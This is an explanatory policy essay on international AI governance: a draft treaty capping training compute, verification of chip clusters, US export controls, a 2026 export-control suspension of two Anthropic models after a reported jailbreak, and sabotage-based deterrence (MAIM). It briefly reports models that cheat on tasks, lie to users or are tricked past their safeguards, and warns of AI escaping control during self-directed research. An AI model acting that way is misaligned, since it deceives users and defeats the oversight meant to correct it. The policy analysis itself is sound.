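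The main limit is on training, the process in which an AI system learns from data. Scher and colleagues measure its scale by the total number of calculations:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

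The treaty's limits would forbid anyone to train another model like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025 and took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them on a large scale. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving AI control problems and governments had dealt with other dangers such as concentrated power.

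A limit on training would not work for long by itself. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without asking permission. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, a restriction its drafters call regrettable but necessary.

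As a first check, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, and place it in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories and the use of declared chips. To find secret projects, the parties would rely on their intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers, and whistleblowers, who could receive asylum abroad. The council could also order inspections of suspicious sites on 24 hours' notice.

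Enforcement would start with trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment of any state or group trying to build superintelligence, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and would remain subject to the same measures.

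Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. They assume that every government believes p, in the illustration, is high. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues also has to work against a government that believes p is low, so they want to keep the threat of force in reserve for leaders who mistakenly expect superintelligence to benefit them.

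### Would leaders believe in the danger?

In the illustration, leaders' decisions depend on the chance of disaster they believe in, whatever the true chance. A president who puts it at 2 percent will race even if scientists put it at 20 percent. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

They reply that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is far more than governments accept from nuclear power. But a 2023 survey they cite shows that experts disagree about the danger. In it, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. A leader who does not want to believe in the danger can therefore find researchers who agree. Even if both sides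 believed the risk was 10 percent, that might not be enough, since in the illustration this belief leads to restraint only if each side trusts the other.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), suggests that a terrorist attack carried out with AI, or a near miss, could quickly change governments' beliefs. It cites the cooperation that followed the September 11 attacks and the Cuban Missile Crisis. But leaders might also blame such an event on a foreign enemy and conclude that they need better AI to defend themselves.

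Scher and colleagues offer two ways for governments to proceed without fully agreeing on the risk of extinction. Governments could begin with less demanding steps, such as sharing information, and add restrictions as their concern grew. They might also support a halt for other reasons, including mass unemployment and the use of AI in biological attacks. It is much less clear whether those reasons would justify a halt lasting decades.

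### Would they think they could control it?

A leader can accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general and still trust their own country's engineers. Aschenbrenner takes roughly this view. In the illustration, such a leader assumes p is low and races.

Katzke and Futerman would reply to this leader that if AI improves fast enough to give one country a decisive advantage, that country's engineers will have very little time to learn how to control it. Scher and colleagues add that companies have not solved much easier problems. People can still trick today's models into ignoring their rules, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Some companies hope to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this could work, but warn that early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy enough to work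 on it.

These replies show that confidence is risky, but not that leaders will give it up, especially if they trust their own laboratories more than their rival's. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the problem with a case in which the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as a loss of control. A government that puts survival first will go ahead because stopping seems riskier.

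The same case shows what an agreement could achieve. If the United States could be confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 percent, stopping would be the safer choice. Washington would only need better evidence about China and would not have to lower its opinion of its own engineers.

### Could they check on each other?

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about getting that evidence, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers, which satellites can see. They do not think states could control AI in general, because armies and civilians use much the same systems. But they think a superintelligence project would stand out from ordinary uses, and inspectors could check it without learning much about anything else.

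The MIRI draft makes this look harder. It aims only to stop superintelligence, yet it covers clusters of 16 chips and whole fields of research. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the banned level of training, so 1,000 running at the same speed would take about 12 days.

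Breaking that limit would not produce superintelligence, since the limit includes a safety margin. A training run a thousand times larger would take those 1,000 chips about 32 years. A hidden project of this size would be a serious danger only if its researchers also found much better methods, which depends on how well the research ban works. The ban may be the hardest part to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that could help, some aimed at covert projects. Scher and colleagues think large secret efforts would probably be discovered, but a few researchers with ordinary computers might not be.

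Governments would also start without knowing where all the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has identified facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but not the other 4.5 million or so. It relied on public sources, and intelligence agencies presumably know more. But the search becomes intractable as facilities get smaller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends tracking the chips themselves instead of hoping to detect rogue data centers. It also warns that very capable AI might help a cheating state defeat the checks.

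Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about the long run. They describe six largely independent ways to check on large-scale AI projects. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and spies. A cheating state would have to get past all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the hardware checks until engineers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

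Imperfect checks may be good enough, depending on how much each side fears losing. With the milder fear in the illustration, a state at p = 12 percent needs only 36 percent confidence in its rival, which spies and whistleblowers might provide. With the stronger fear, it needs 87 percent, which may be more than current methods can provide.

More thorough inspections could raise confidence, but they could also make a state less secure. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they expose its weaknesses. Katzke and Futerman expect states to accept some exposure because the danger is so great. A government that sees the other side as a mortal enemy will want to inspect more and reveal less.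 The MIRI draft would let the United States or China block a surprise inspection of its own territory, because the council must approve each one by consensus. The other country would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

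## Could a threat narrative lead strong states to keep AI from others?

A government that does not trust its rival enough to stop building AI can treat the technology as a weapon, keep building it, and still try to keep it from everyone else. This is non-proliferation, and it differs from joint restraint mainly in who makes the sacrifice. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both give something up, whereas non-proliferation lets the states that already have the technology keep it while the rest go without.

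Both versions of the threat narrative can lead strong states to keep AI from others. The rival framing directly supports keeping advanced AI from China. The technology framing can lead to much the same policy if officials trust domestic laboratories more than foreign ones and so restrict only foreigners. It is also easier to win voters' support for denying AI to others than for halting development, because domestic companies lose some customers but keep their research programs, and no foreign inspectors have to visit.

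However, the word covers two different policies. Two rivals can cooperate to keep a technology from third countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Or one rival can try to keep it from the other, as the United States has done with AI chips since 2022.

### How Washington and Moscow came to share an interest

In the 1950s the United States was willing to give its allies some access to nuclear weapons. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), writes that the Eisenhower administration began sharing nuclear technology within NATO after the crises of 1956 and 1957. The administration hoped to keep the Europeans from building independent arsenals, but the sharing made them more interested in nuclear weapons.

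The Soviet Union worried most about West Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) traces Soviet pressure on Berlin in the late 1950s and early 1960s partly to the fear that a nuclear-armed West Germany would challenge the division of the country. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, thought Moscow might regard a West German move toward its own nuclear force as grounds for war. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 eased that fear indirectly by prohibiting tests in the atmosphere, which made it much harder for a country without the bomb to develop one.

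American fears grew when China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964. The CIA had described China as "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if a country that poor could build one, many others could too. A government committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that the United States would lose influence in Asia and the Middle East as regional powers armed themselves. So Washington feared for its dominance as well as its safety, and Cameron finds that Moscow had similar fears.

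The remaining obstacle was Washington's plan for a NATO fleet of missile ships with multinational crews, which would give West Germany a part in nuclear operations while leaving the United States a veto. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, identifies the deal that Washington and Moscow worked out over this fleet between 1964 and 1966 as the often overlooked step that opened the way to a treaty. According to Cameron, both sides finally compromised because of signs that India was moving toward a bomb. The United States quietly let the fleet plan lapse. The Soviet Union accepted West Germany as a permanent member of a NATO committee that would discuss nuclear planning, and stopped asking for a ban on the existing arrangement under which allied troops trained to deliver American weapons.

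### What each side gave

The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In exchange, they were supposed to get peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament from the states that had the bomb.

Both halves of that exchange were weaker than they sound. Members could keep trading civilian nuclear technology with countries that stayed outside the treaty, and the United States was reluctant to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. The treaty also obliges its members only to "pursue" disarmament measures, not to conclude any. Cameron, drawing on the work of Matthew Harries, explains that enough non-nuclear states signed anyway because they valued the security of a world in which other countries had also given up the bomb. The disarmament language helped them present signing as a contribution to peace rather than an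 acceptance of second-class status.

The superpowers meanwhile kept building nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, told the Senate that the test ban could increase American superiority because the United States was better at underground testing, which the ban still allowed. Cameron argues that later improvements to the American arsenal also helped limit proliferation by reassuring allies who might otherwise have wanted their own weapons. Fear of the bomb's spread therefore led to a treaty that restrained other countries, but it also gave Washington another reason to modernize its arsenal.

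### Why it worked, and for whom

More than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, attributes much of this gap to a sustained American effort to slow, halt or reverse the spread. The United States used treaties, security guarantees, sanctions and even preventive military action, against friends as well as enemies. In Gavin's account, it wanted protection from nuclear attack and the freedom to act abroad, and any benefit to the rest of the world was a by-product. Bell and colleagues (2023) summarise research on particular successes, including American pressure that led West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs.

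Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the United States could not have done this alone. Their game-theoretic model combines two scholarly views of the treaty, as a bargain that most countries wanted and as a cartel that the superpowers imposed. In the model, most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, so they comply voluntarily as long as others do. A few want the bomb regardless and have to be coerced. Coercion is practical for the superpowers only if there are few such states and the superpowers work together. If they didn't cooperate, one superpower could bear the burden of punishing a state while the other won it over with help or protection.

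Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They find support for the model in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the treaty or broke it. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had doubted.

Nuti doubts that fear of proliferation drove the change. He thinks the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike American territory made Washington anxious to stabilise Europe, and that this partly explains the cooperation on non-proliferation. He also cites a Soviet diplomat who described the treaty as directed against West Germany and said an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. Washington made exceptions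 as well. After failing to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan, it asked them not to publicise or test their weapons. President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's program that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

The record therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that two hostile states can cooperate to deny a weapon to others when both expect to lose from its spread, and that they become less strict when something else matters more to them. McDonnell reaches a similar view from three early Cold War cases, finding that rivals cooperate more easily on nuclear risks when neither expects to gain on the other, when leaders think in the long term, and when cheating is hard to hide. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but American policy on AI chips is not designed to meet the first condition.

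### American chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the first broad restrictions. They reflected the rival framing. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), they were meant to stop China from acquiring advanced chips and supercomputer parts that could help modernize its armed forces. A year later, BIS extended the restrictions to less capable chips and more chipmaking equipment. It also required licenses for exports to more countries because China had been buying through intermediaries.

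In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares it to wartime rationing. A group of close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, would have had none. Dozens of other countries, including India, Israel and Poland, would have faced national caps, though companies could have obtained more chips by meeting American requirements. The rule also added a control on the weights of advanced models. Of all the American measures, the rule was the most like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it offered access in return for assurances. But the United States set the terms alone, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce them.

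The Trump administration has treated access to chips partly as something to trade. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. It suspended this rule in November after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, one of its more powerful AI chips, to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The administration presumably would not allow such sales if it regarded the H200 as the equivalent of bomb-grade uranium.

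On November 16, 2026, BIS tightened the controls again by restricting access to chips that never enter China. Until then, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in a data center abroad. A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center anywhere in the world that will give a company based in China or another restricted country more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

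The new rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion. American companies in those countries are exempt if they file reports. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule is not a ban, since suppliers can apply for a license.

The limit leaves Chinese companies a lot of room. Going by Scher and colleagues' figures, 750 H100s would take about 16 days to complete a training run at the level their treaty would ban. BIS adds up capacity across data centers only if they are linked, so a company might also rent from several unlinked ones, although chips spread out this way are less useful for a single large training run.

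### Do the controls slow China or push it to make its own chips?

Chinese companies' behavior suggests that the controls have made advanced computing harder for them to get. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Diffusion Rule came out, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other American cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had built around three gigawatts of data center capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. They would have had less reason to go abroad if they could have bought equally good chips at home. But some of that capacity presumably serves customers outside China, so it is only a rough measure of what the controls denied them.

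Nobody yet knows what strict controls would do, because for four years China's largest technology companies could legally rent the foreign chips they could not buy. Their progress in that time is weak evidence of how they would have done without those chips.

China also appears to be pushing toward self-sufficiency, for example through the chip fund that Werner cites. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports a May 2025 warning from BIS that using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, risked violating American rules. Officials probably would not have issued the warning unless they expected demand for those chips. But Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so the controls can explain only part of the effort. They probably made it more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia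 a reason to buy Chinese chips.

Abiri reports that the gap between American and Chinese models is shrinking, which fits either view. It could mean that Chinese companies caught up despite a shortage of chips, or that the shortage kept them from overtaking the Americans. In September 2025, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* that China already had several strong models of its own. The Decoder expected Chinese companies to keep relying on these models until training on chips like Nvidia's went far beyond what domestic hardware allows.

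The controls probably both hold back Chinese laboratories and strengthen Chinese chipmakers, but at different speeds. The laboratories run short of chips at once, while a domestic chip industry takes many years to build. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects superintelligence soon, can therefore accept that controls will eventually strengthen Chinese chipmakers and still favor them, because he thinks the contest will be over by then. If AI develops over decades, the same controls may give the United States a short advantage but leave it unable to deny chips to China later.

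### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of two AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mythos had alarmed officials because it could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order was the first known American use of export controls against a specific frontier model.

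According to Anthropic's statement, reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026), the government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had seen involved only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. This account comes from a company with an obvious interest, though the government did not publish a competing one at the time.

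Anthropic shut both models off for everyone, Americans included, rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. A few days before the end of the month, it received permission to bring back Mythos on a limited basis. In a June 30 letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that exports of the two models no longer required a license. He said the government had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune.

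The episode shows how the technology framing can turn into a policy against foreigners. If Anthropic was right about the government's reason, the concern was that anyone could misuse Fable for hacking. An American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a Chinese one, yet the order left Americans' access alone and cut off citizens of allied countries. Export control law, which is built around nationality and borders, gave officials a quick way to act. Their choice of that tool may explain the result better than any belief that foreigners were the main danger.

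### Chips and fissile material

Advocates of AI non-proliferation often compare chips with fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a nuclear bomb needs. The comparison is useful up to a point. Advanced AI chips are scarce physical objects that only a few companies can make, and a large AI project needs thousands of them in one place, along with a lot of electricity. A government that controls the supply can slow a newcomer without knowing exactly what the newcomer plans to do.

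But physics sets the minimum amount of uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, while the number of chips needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. A limit on chips therefore has to tighten over time. Chips can also be used remotely, so BIS had to extend its controls to foreign data centers. A country can use chips located in Malaysia without importing them, but it needs physical possession of uranium to build a bomb.

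A trained model is even harder to contain. Copying a nuclear warhead requires more fissile material, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Anthropic could withdraw Fable in one evening because the model ran on computers under its control. If it had published the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does with its models, it could not have recalled the copies others had downloaded. Developers can also reproduce some of a closed model's ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the existing one's answers. Anthropic cited distillation as one reason for its 2025 decision to refuse service to companies that are mostly Chinese-owned.

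Civilian use is the biggest obstacle to a bargain. Power stations can run on uranium far below bomb grade, so the nuclear powers could offer energy technology while withholding weapons. Hospitals, banks and armies, however, use much the same AI chips and models. The November rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use, but no such line separates a harmless language model from one that can help with a cyberattack. Countries that go without advanced AI would therefore lose far more peaceful benefits than members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lost by going without the bomb, and would have less reason to comply voluntarily. In Coe and Vaynman's model, enforcement becomes too burdensome when too few states comply voluntarily.

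The United States also lacks a partner in enforcement. China makes strong models and can give them to anyone, so American controls alone cannot keep AI from third countries. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that great power competition is now eroding even the nuclear regime, despite decades of cooperation.

A joint policy would be more plausible if it covered a danger that threatens both countries about equally, such as a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. Keeping such a model from terrorists would give neither country an advantage over the other, which would meet McDonnell's condition for cooperation. Washington would still have to ask for Beijing's help while trying to deny it chips, and Beijing could demand an end to the chip controls in return.

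## Could a threat narrative lead to an attack on a rival's AI program?

Chip controls can slow a rival's AI program, but they do not end it. A government that expects the rival to reach superintelligence anyway and then dominate everyone may want to disable the program while it still can. Political scientists have mostly studied this temptation in connection with nuclear weapons.

### Why a growing rival is hard to trust

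War destroys so much that two governments should usually be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to find one, and traced preventive wars to a commitment problem. A rising state may sincerely promise not to use its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise, and the state will gain by breaking it once it is strong. The other state knows this and may fight while its chances are still good.

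In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. The established state would win 70 percent of the time today, so fighting is worth 60 to it (70 − 10) and 20 to the rising state (30 − 10). Both would do better if the rising state took 35 and promised to let the other keep 65 for good. But if the rising state will soon win 80 percent of the time, it could then get 70 by fighting (80 − 10) and would no longer settle for 35. The established state could then keep 30 at most, so it does better by attacking now, while fighting is worth 60.

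The risk of an attack depends heavily on the size of the shift in power. If the established state's chance of winning fell only from 70 to 60 percent, the rising state would later get 30 by fighting and 35 by keeping its promise, so it would keep the promise. *War as a Commitment Problem* argues more generally that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war.

Leaders have to act on the shift in power they expect, so threat narratives can influence their decisions. Someone who says that the winner of the AI race will rule the world is predicting an extremely large and fast shift. A country that believes this and expects to lose the race has a reason to attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state has built it. The essay also considers Fearon's other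 explanation, that states fight because they hide or exaggerate their strength and so misjudge one another.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney suggests that Washington could reassure other countries by programming its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new system that lacks the same rule. He thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a limit. Without a commitment of this kind, it is hard to see what would restrain a country that no longer had to fear any other.

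Such an attack is preventive. It would be preemptive if China were about to sabotage an American AI project and the United States struck the Chinese units involved first. *War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism behind both kinds of attack, which is that neither side can credibly promise to wait when striking first brings an advantage.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argued that great powers already have reason to sabotage each other's most ambitious AI projects. They thought governments could turn this into a fairly stable form of deterrence, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear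 attack.

A bid for sole control of superintelligence would trigger the sabotage. The main warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and design their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or end with nobody in control of the result. They expect the risk of losing control to alarm even the builder's allies. MAIM therefore rests on treating both the rival and the technology as threats, and a sincere promise of good intentions would not help much if the builder could not control the AI.

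A state that detected such a project would start with spying and escalate only if its rival carried on. The next steps would be covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centers, which Hendrycks and his co-authors regard as a last resort. To make escalation less likely, governments would say in advance what they would respond to, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

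Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat to deter because a bid for dominance would probably fail. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are hard to hide or shelter. Protecting it would take time and money that the builder needs for the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, this would reduce the payoff for racing alone.

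MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence because it works by stopping a project rather than punishing an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think the threat can deter even if the victim might never learn who was responsible. They want it to give governments some years to set up inspections. The MIRI draft treaty also keeps force in reserve, but for breaches of a rule that its members have accepted. In MAIM's simplest form, each state would decide for itself when a rival had gone too far.

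*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that this kind of regime may arise by default. It would be stable only if each side could see and disrupt the other's projects.

Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims. He estimates how likely each claim is in the case where the United States is ahead, assuming the earlier claims hold.

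| Claim | Estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% | Nuclear weapons might still protect China |
| China then does enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing |

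Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or attacks will hold back American AI in this way. The figures are one analyst's judgment, but they show how much has to go right. Delaney's numbers also give a probability of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) for the worst outcome, in which China attacks and the United States does not back down.

### Could states see the danger in time?

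In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misread a rival's progress. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, because it needs no new buildings. Arnold's example is DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior American officials and was built with much less computing infrastructure than DeepSeek's American competitors used.

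Arnold adds that many laboratories work on frontier AI, often at several sites, and that a breakthrough could come too quickly for anyone to respond. Spying creates another difficulty, because a spy who can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence can probably also steal what is needed to reach it first.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also say that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is true, but a state that has prepared to sabotage its rival and announced that it will do so can attack more quickly because of a mistake. MAIM is safer than an unplanned scramble only if governments adopt the transparency measures along with the threats, and the threats are easier to adopt because they don't require anyone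 else's consent.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents a disagreement about what follows when states can't see one another's AI progress. In her chapter, the political scientist Sarah Kreps sees the greatest danger in a long period in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so she would prefer fast development that rivals can observe. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself causes accidents and crises. Kreps assumes that governments could follow one another's progress through information such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use, but a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to stop publishing it.

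### Where would the line be?

Critics also doubt that states could agree on what should trigger an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor. A company might give AI a little more of its research each month, so that no single step looked like a reason to risk a war. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it could be hard to tell who had carried out an attack, or whether it had worked.

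Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where the threshold lies. Small acts of sabotage could serve as warnings, and governments could clarify their limits by talking to each other.

The power grid example only partly fits AI. An attack that takes down a grid is sudden and obvious, while an AI project grows gradually and out of sight. Ambiguity about what would provoke an attack might still make a government cautious. But it could also lead two governments to set the threshold in different places, and the one building AI might learn of the difference only when its program was attacked.

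### What if the project can survive an attack?

A government that took the threat seriously would want to protect its project. It could move computing underground or spread it over many sites, and improve its defenses against hackers. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if these measures made milder forms of sabotage useless, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

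For now, AI computing is concentrated in a few places, and Delaney notes that hardening it would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. But a country that followed this advice would leave its most valuable technology exposed to its main adversary. The advice also conflicts with non-proliferation, another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, because better security for a model's weights keeps out both terrorists and foreign saboteurs.

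Researchers at RAND propose nearly the reverse. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. If each side could absorb an attack, neither would gain much from launching one. But resilience would also protect a state that really was trying to dominate the others, so this approach appeals most to people who doubt that superintelligence could overcome a country's defenses.

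### Would the threat deter, or start a war?

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that a state threatened with sabotage loses its AI program whether it gives the program up or defies the threat and is sabotaged. If the two losses are about the same, the state may as well try to build. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would at least slow the project and push the builder toward less risky methods. A state that carried on would also have revealed its intentions, and others "could then justifiably consider sober next steps". Defiance is thus worse than obedience mainly because it could lead to a larger conflict.

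Whether leaders would run that risk depends on how much they think superintelligence could do. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that it would not let a country disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or build a perfect defense against one. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons, and keep its systems off networks. The attacker could never properly test its plan. If he is right, a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion and would not need to attack a rival's data centers.

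Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that being right about this would not be enough to keep the peace, because a leader who believes a rival is about to gain a disarming first strike could launch a preventive attack even if the weapon is a fantasy. An exaggerated threat narrative could therefore help cause a war.

### The debate over China's bomb, 1963–64

American officials faced a similar choice when China was close to testing a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy considered a nuclear-armed China a grave danger. In July 1963 he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator at the test ban talks in Moscow, to find out whether Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, but officials in Washington kept studying the options, including covert and open attacks.

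Robert Johnson, a policy planner at the State Department, argued against an attack. He thought a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, because the United States would still be vastly stronger and China would have to be careful. He also thought an unprovoked attack would do serious political damage, might miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and would probably only delay the Chinese program.

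On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. But if the two countries ended up fighting for some other reason, the United States would look closely at striking China's nuclear sites. Ten days later McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested its bomb on October 16.

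The officials who most wanted action generally expected the bomb to change a great deal, while the planner who argued most fully for restraint expected it to change little. The theory of commitment problems would predict this pattern. But other things also held the president back, including the coming election. He was running as the safer choice on war, and the vote was seven weeks after the September meeting.

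American intelligence had made mistakes, too. In late August, analysts estimated that the test would come after the end of the year. They also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium. If the United States had bombed the sites its analysts considered most important, it might not have stopped the test. The analysts made these mistakes even though a nuclear program has large, distinctive buildings to photograph, which supports Arnold's worry about misreading a rival.

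### How often do states attack?

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He calls such attacks relatively rare, though governments have seriously considered others. More than 30 states have explored getting nuclear weapons, and some were attacked more than once, so most programs were never attacked. Some attacks, such as the Allied sabotage of Germany's program in the Second World War, took place during wars that had started for other reasons.

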